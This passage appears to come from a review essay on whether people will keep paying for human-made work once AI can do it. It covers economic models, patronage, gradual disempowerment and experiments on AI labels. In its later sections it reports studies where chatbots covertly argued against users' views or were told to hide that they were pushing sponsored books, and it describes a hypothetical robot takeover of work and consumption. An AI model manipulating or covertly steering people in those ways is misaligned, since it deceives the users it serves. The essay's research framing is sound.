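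*Resolving the automation paradox* offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy. Perhaps money from outside mainly preserves the system a country already has, which would be good news for democracies that become rich through AI. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, offices and army, so it isn't evidence of how a democracy would treat people it didn't need.

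For culture, Kulveit and colleagues use a different comparison, with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many now produce more elaborate traditional art than before, share their knowledge online and have stronger ties with one another, but they have little influence over the countries they live in. Conquest put them in that position, so their experience is a poor guide to how AI might push people aside. But it shows that a culture can flourish, and find admirers and buyers, while other people make most of the important decisions.

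### Who would be buying

Human-touch workers could not support themselves just by hiring one another, because they would also need food, housing and other things that machines make. Suppose the owners of machines receive $100 and spend $5 of it on human services, while workers spend 30% of their wages on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Total wages would be $5 divided by 0.7, or about $7.14. Wages would double if the owners doubled their spending on human services, and would fall to zero if the owners stopped, even if workers still valued one another's services.

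In earlier work, Imas showed that an economy could shrink if the owners already had all they wanted and displaced workers had no money. He now thinks that competition for status will keep the owners spending. Their spending may save the jobs, but it leaves workers dependent on the tastes of a fairly small group of customers, much as court musicians once were.

The government could spread the money more widely by taxing the owners and paying everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on a state that used to depend on their taxes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicts that many citizens would become full-time activists, since the best way to get richer would be to persuade the government to give their group more. He thinks governments would then have a reason to restrict protest.

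AI systems might also become buyers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030, take over almost all remaining work and become the world's main consumers. People end up as a minority of both customers and voters. Unless the robots shared people's liking for human performers, demand for those performers would make up a smaller share of the economy, even if people liked them as much as before. The scenario requires governments to give robots rights they don't have now.

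### Shareholders and voters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that AI systems would end up with the money. If they earn no wages, the income goes to their owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new AIs could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Human owners would still be the main customers for culture and could pay for whatever they valued, including human artists. The essay expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands and considers this much more likely than all humans losing it.

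This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be left to pay for human work. It is much less reassuring for the workers, who would have rich patrons but no leverage over them. Duvenaud also doubts that ownership is as safe as it sounds. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but as he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

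Duvenaud concedes that people might permanently keep a small share of the wealth, and even that could buy a great deal. If the economy grew to a thousand times its present size, 0.1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. People could afford all the concerts and handmade furniture they wanted while having almost no say over the other 99.9% of the economy.

Borretti thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that existing institutions will carry on. He points to retired people, whom he calls the most powerful group in every Western country even though they don't have jobs. They vote in large numbers and can concentrate on protecting their pensions, while workers have other interests to defend. This is evidence that people can keep political power without being able to strike. But retirees live in countries that still need workers and soldiers, most of whom have elderly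 parents and expect to grow old themselves.

The example of retired people doesn't help the human touch objection much. Retired people get their influence from votes and from institutions that respect those votes. If votes and institutions are enough to protect people after AI, people won't need jobs as musicians or waiters to keep their power, and if they aren't enough, those jobs would give people very little to bargain with.

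## Experiments and markets where people choose between humans and AI

Few hospital patients or cafe customers have had to choose between a human and a capable robot, but experimenters can create a small version of that choice, for example by selling the same picture labelled as either human-made or AI-made. Some markets already offer the choice, since people can now get music, company and a game of chess from machines.

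### Wanting what others can't have

Imas's forecast relies on the idea that people value things more when others want them and can't get them. Imas and Madarasz (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this with custom T-shirts. Their 118 participants, in groups of four, six or eight, wrote down the most they would pay for a shirt. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and everyone who had bid more than that bought a shirt at the drawn price. Underbidding could only make someone miss a bargain, so people had good reason to bid honestly. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 when everyone could buy.

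In a second experiment, 274 people bid in auctions, with one shirt for each group. Excluding people at random raised bids by an average of $0.78, which is large relative to the average bid of $1.41. Excluding the people who wanted the shirt least had a much weaker effect, which suggests that the pleasure comes from having something others would have liked.

These experiments didn't involve AI, and nobody bought the T-shirt for its human touch. If anything, they support Trammell's point that people can satisfy a desire for exclusivity with almost any scarce object.

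Imas bases the link to AI on later work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print described as human-made, but only 21% to one described as AI-generated. Imas attributes the difference to people assuming that an AI image can always be reproduced, whatever the seller promises.

The percentages measure how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not which print is worth more. Suppose a human-made print is worth $10 when there are many copies. As the only copy, it would be worth $14.40. An AI print that also started at $10 would rise to $12.10, but one that started at $20, perhaps because it was prettier, would rise to $24.20, more than the human-made one. The result also matters most for things that sellers can make in a single copy, and less for things like songs, because most listeners don't mind that others can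 hear them too.

### The same work under a different label

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran an early test with poetry in 2024, using ChatGPT 3.5, a model now far behind the best. They asked 1,634 people to tell its poems from those of famous poets such as Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. People got it right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated the AI's poems higher on most qualities, but they rated a poem lower when told that AI wrote it, whether or not it had.

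*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) also found that people rated art lower when it had an AI label. According to Columbia Business School, half of the 28 images were lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half were AI imitations. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments. An AI label lowers people's ratings of a painting's beauty, profundity and worth, and researchers have found comparable effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines. Ratings also drop when people learn that AI made a picture they have already judged, so less careful viewing can't fully explain the effect.

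Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect for sympathy in nine studies with 6,282 participants. They had AI write replies to people describing emotional situations. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive if they believed a human had written them, especially when the replies expressed shared feeling and care. This fits Susskind's suggestion that people in distress want somebody who can feel what they feel.

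The objection's first premise holds up well, at least for art and comfort. People value human origin for its own sake, since they value it even when they can't detect it.

It is less clear how much more people will pay for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. A student at Rotterdam School of Management found that an AI label reduced the amount people said they would pay for an artwork. Both results measure what people say they would pay, which may differ from what they would actually pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labeled as human or AI work and used real incentives to measure what they would give up to finish it. People who thought AI had written the story rated it significantly lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing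 to pay as much money, and do as much work, for the ending. The experiment used only one story, and a reader halfway through a plot may want the ending whoever wrote it. Still, the objection depends on people paying more for human work, and in this experiment they did not.

Buyers will also knowingly pay for AI art. Christie's first auction devoted to it, in early 2025, brought in $728,784 despite protests from artists (van Heerden, 2025, *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art*). That is a small sum for a major auction house, and the works had named human artists, so the buyers may have been paying partly for the human involvement.

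### Proving who made it

If people pay extra only because of a label, that premium can shrink when they stop trusting the label, even if they value human work as much as before. Suppose buyers would pay $30 for a print they knew was human-made and $20 for an identical AI print. A seller can then earn another $10 on an AI print by labeling it "human-made". Once buyers suspect that half the prints with that label are fakes, they will pay about $25 for one. If they suspect nine in ten are, they will pay $21. An honest artist then earns a premium of only $1 for hours of work and may well give up, which raises the share of fakes further.

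The legal scholar Geddes reports that artists have found AI-generated works on sale under their names. The artists often have no legal remedy, because copyright doesn't protect a style and most fakes aren't close copies of any particular work. *Beauty Is Human* finds that people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it, so buyers may be most likely to be fooled by the pictures they would pay most for.

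In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes hearing the rock band Geese for the first time and immediately looking up everything about them, even the origin of their name. The songs meant more to him as he learned about the band. This is a persuasive account of what a human artist adds, but a seller can also invent a backstory. In 2025, a band called The Velvet Sundown gained over a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its profile described it as a synthetic music project.

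Customers can easily tell that a worker is human when they are in the same room, as with bar pianists, nurses, waiters and childcare workers. AI work passed off as human therefore threatens Imas's broad relational sector less than it threatens illustrators and novelists. The problem grows as services move online, where a client may know a therapist or tutor only through text. McGurk and Khachaturov want to treat proof of human origin as part of the labor market's infrastructure, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to emerge. Honest human sellers would probably have to pay for certification, though.

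### Where machines already compete

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images crowded out human-made ones in an online stock-image marketplace with more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 artists and other producers. Goldberg told Stanford's business school that the possibility of AI squeezing people out of such markets altogether is "a real policy concern". Many of the buyers were bloggers looking for an illustration or businesses that needed a picture for a pamphlet. They had little reason to care who made the image, so the "human touch" objection never applied to much of this work.

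In music, listeners have been slower to switch. The streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new music on the service, but that they made up only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer thought up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. Listeners may play few AI tracks because they never come across them, rather than because they want human musicians. Most new songs by humans also go almost unheard, and in a survey for Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music.

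AI can outperform people at fundraising, a job that seems to depend on personal contact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers and an AI each tried, in text conversations, to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The canvassers could not use their faces or voices, which presumably matter a great deal in canvassing. Even so, a charity that raises money by text would have little reason to employ them.

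The evidence from therapy is harder to interpret. In a 2025 trial of a chatbot called Therabot, 106 people with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used it for four weeks, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. They also reported a bond with it comparable to what patients report with human therapists. But the trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and many people who use such chatbots don't have a therapist. A lonely person who talks to an AI companion at midnight may also have no one else to talk to. Widespread use of these products shows that people will accept a machine when the alternative is nothing, but it doesn't show that they prefer a machine to a human.

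Chess, Susskind's example, is the best case for the objection. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs now play each other in online tournaments, but human chess has the big audiences and famous players. Spectators use the programs to see who is winning, which makes human games easier to follow. Organizers check players for hidden devices because a game is pointless if a computer is secretly choosing the moves.

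Few other jobs are likely to work like this. A chess game is a contest between two people, so a stronger machine doesn't replace it, just as motorcycles didn't replace footraces. Medical treatment, for example, is not a contest to most patients. Chess also supports very few full-time professionals, and most of them are among the best players in the world.

### Habit and better substitutes

Demand for human work could shrink because people get used to machines doing it and stop minding. Most experiments on labels can't detect this, because they measure preferences only once. Comparing younger and older people isn't enough, since the young may change their minds as they age. Researchers would need to offer the same choice to the same people over several years, or to people of the same age in different decades.

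In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI tracked 981 ChatGPT users for only four weeks and found that those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers didn't decide how much each person used it, so perhaps lonely people simply talk to chatbots more. The study also didn't measure whether people would pay for a human singer or nurse.

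Chess gives some reason to doubt that people will stop preferring humans as they get used to AI. Young fans have never known a time when a human was the strongest player, yet they still watch humans play. But they grew up with parents, coaches and online stars who also followed human chess. A child whose first music teacher and first confidant were AIs might not learn to want a person in those roles, and nobody who grew up that way is an adult yet.

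Better substitutes could reduce demand for human work even if nobody's preferences changed. Someone might always prefer a human guitar teacher to an AI one of equal quality, yet choose the AI because it is free, available at any hour and never impatient. In a survey, this person would still report the same preference for humans. Trammell's argument that human company takes up the buyer's time works in the same way. Most of the experiments hold quality equal to isolate the effect of the label, so they provide little evidence of how much better a machine would have to be before people switched.

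### Could AI talk people out of it?

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. In February 2026, Kulveit argued that this may stop being reasonable when AI is much more capable than people, and compared us to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has real wishes, but her parents can usually change them. They may manipulate her, though often they need only point out a consequence or let her try something new. She will probably also pick up their religion and their feelings about their country without being persuaded by argument. Societies partly protect children from adults who would exploit this, and Kulveit thinks adults may come to need similar protection from AI.

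If he is right, forecasts based on what people want today are unreliable. A company that sold AI companions would have a motive to make human friends seem tiresome. Concert promoters would want to make human performers seem appealing and could use the same technology, so persuasion needn't always work against human performers.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that AI shifted political attitudes more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practiced against it. The advantage came from speed and volume, and it vanished when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't necessarily put people on their guard. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026), participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants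 argued less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI. Many assumed that the AI's opinion was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing back.

The effects seem much weaker in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. People seldom choose to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot designed to persuade them, so experiments that require it probably exaggerate the danger.

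Even the large effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside such studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

These results weaken the idea that current chatbots could argue people out of liking human musicians. They are less useful for testing Kulveit's comparison. People often have a party or an identity to defend in politics, but may care much less about who composed the music in a cafe. Parents also shape a child mainly by deciding what the child sees and does every day. An AI that chose someone's music, suggested their evening plans and kept them company would have more of that kind of influence than a chatbot that occasionally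 brings up economic policy.

AI may not need to change people's tastes to change what they choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalog, with a random fifth of the titles designated as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot tried to sell the sponsored books, 61.2% did. A clear "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Chatbots instructed to hide what they were doing still got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, and very few people could identify which books the chatbot had promoted.

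If the sponsored titles had been AI-written novels, human novelists would have lost many of those sales, though readers might still have told surveys that they preferred human authors. It wouldn't matter that persuasion fades within months, because the seller would only have to steer each purchase as it happened. Disclosure might help more in other settings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy questions tested.

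### When AI work is everywhere

People might also value human work more as machine work becomes common. In the experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar, people thought more highly of a human artist's contribution to a work made with AI if they had first seen art that AI produced alone. Widespread AI art could have the same effect on buyers generally, as long as they could still tell which artists were human.

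Imas thinks that once cameras could record what things looked like, painters turned to what cameras couldn't do, which led to Impressionism and later to Cubism and abstract art. He expects AI to become another tool for artists and to push them toward work in which their own lives matter more. He points out that an AI album as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights* wouldn't persuade anyone to pay $6,500 to see it performed live.

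Admiration for human work can grow while spending on it shrinks. If the price of a handmade picture rose by half but the number sold fell by nine-tenths, artists' total income from them would drop by 85%. A reader of Imas's essay predicted that many more people would make art with AI but fewer would win lasting recognition, with institutions and platforms deciding whose work counted. The history of photography offers some support for this worry. As Imas acknowledges, many portrait painters lost their livelihoods when their customers turned to photographers. The fame of Monet and Van Gogh did not help those painters.
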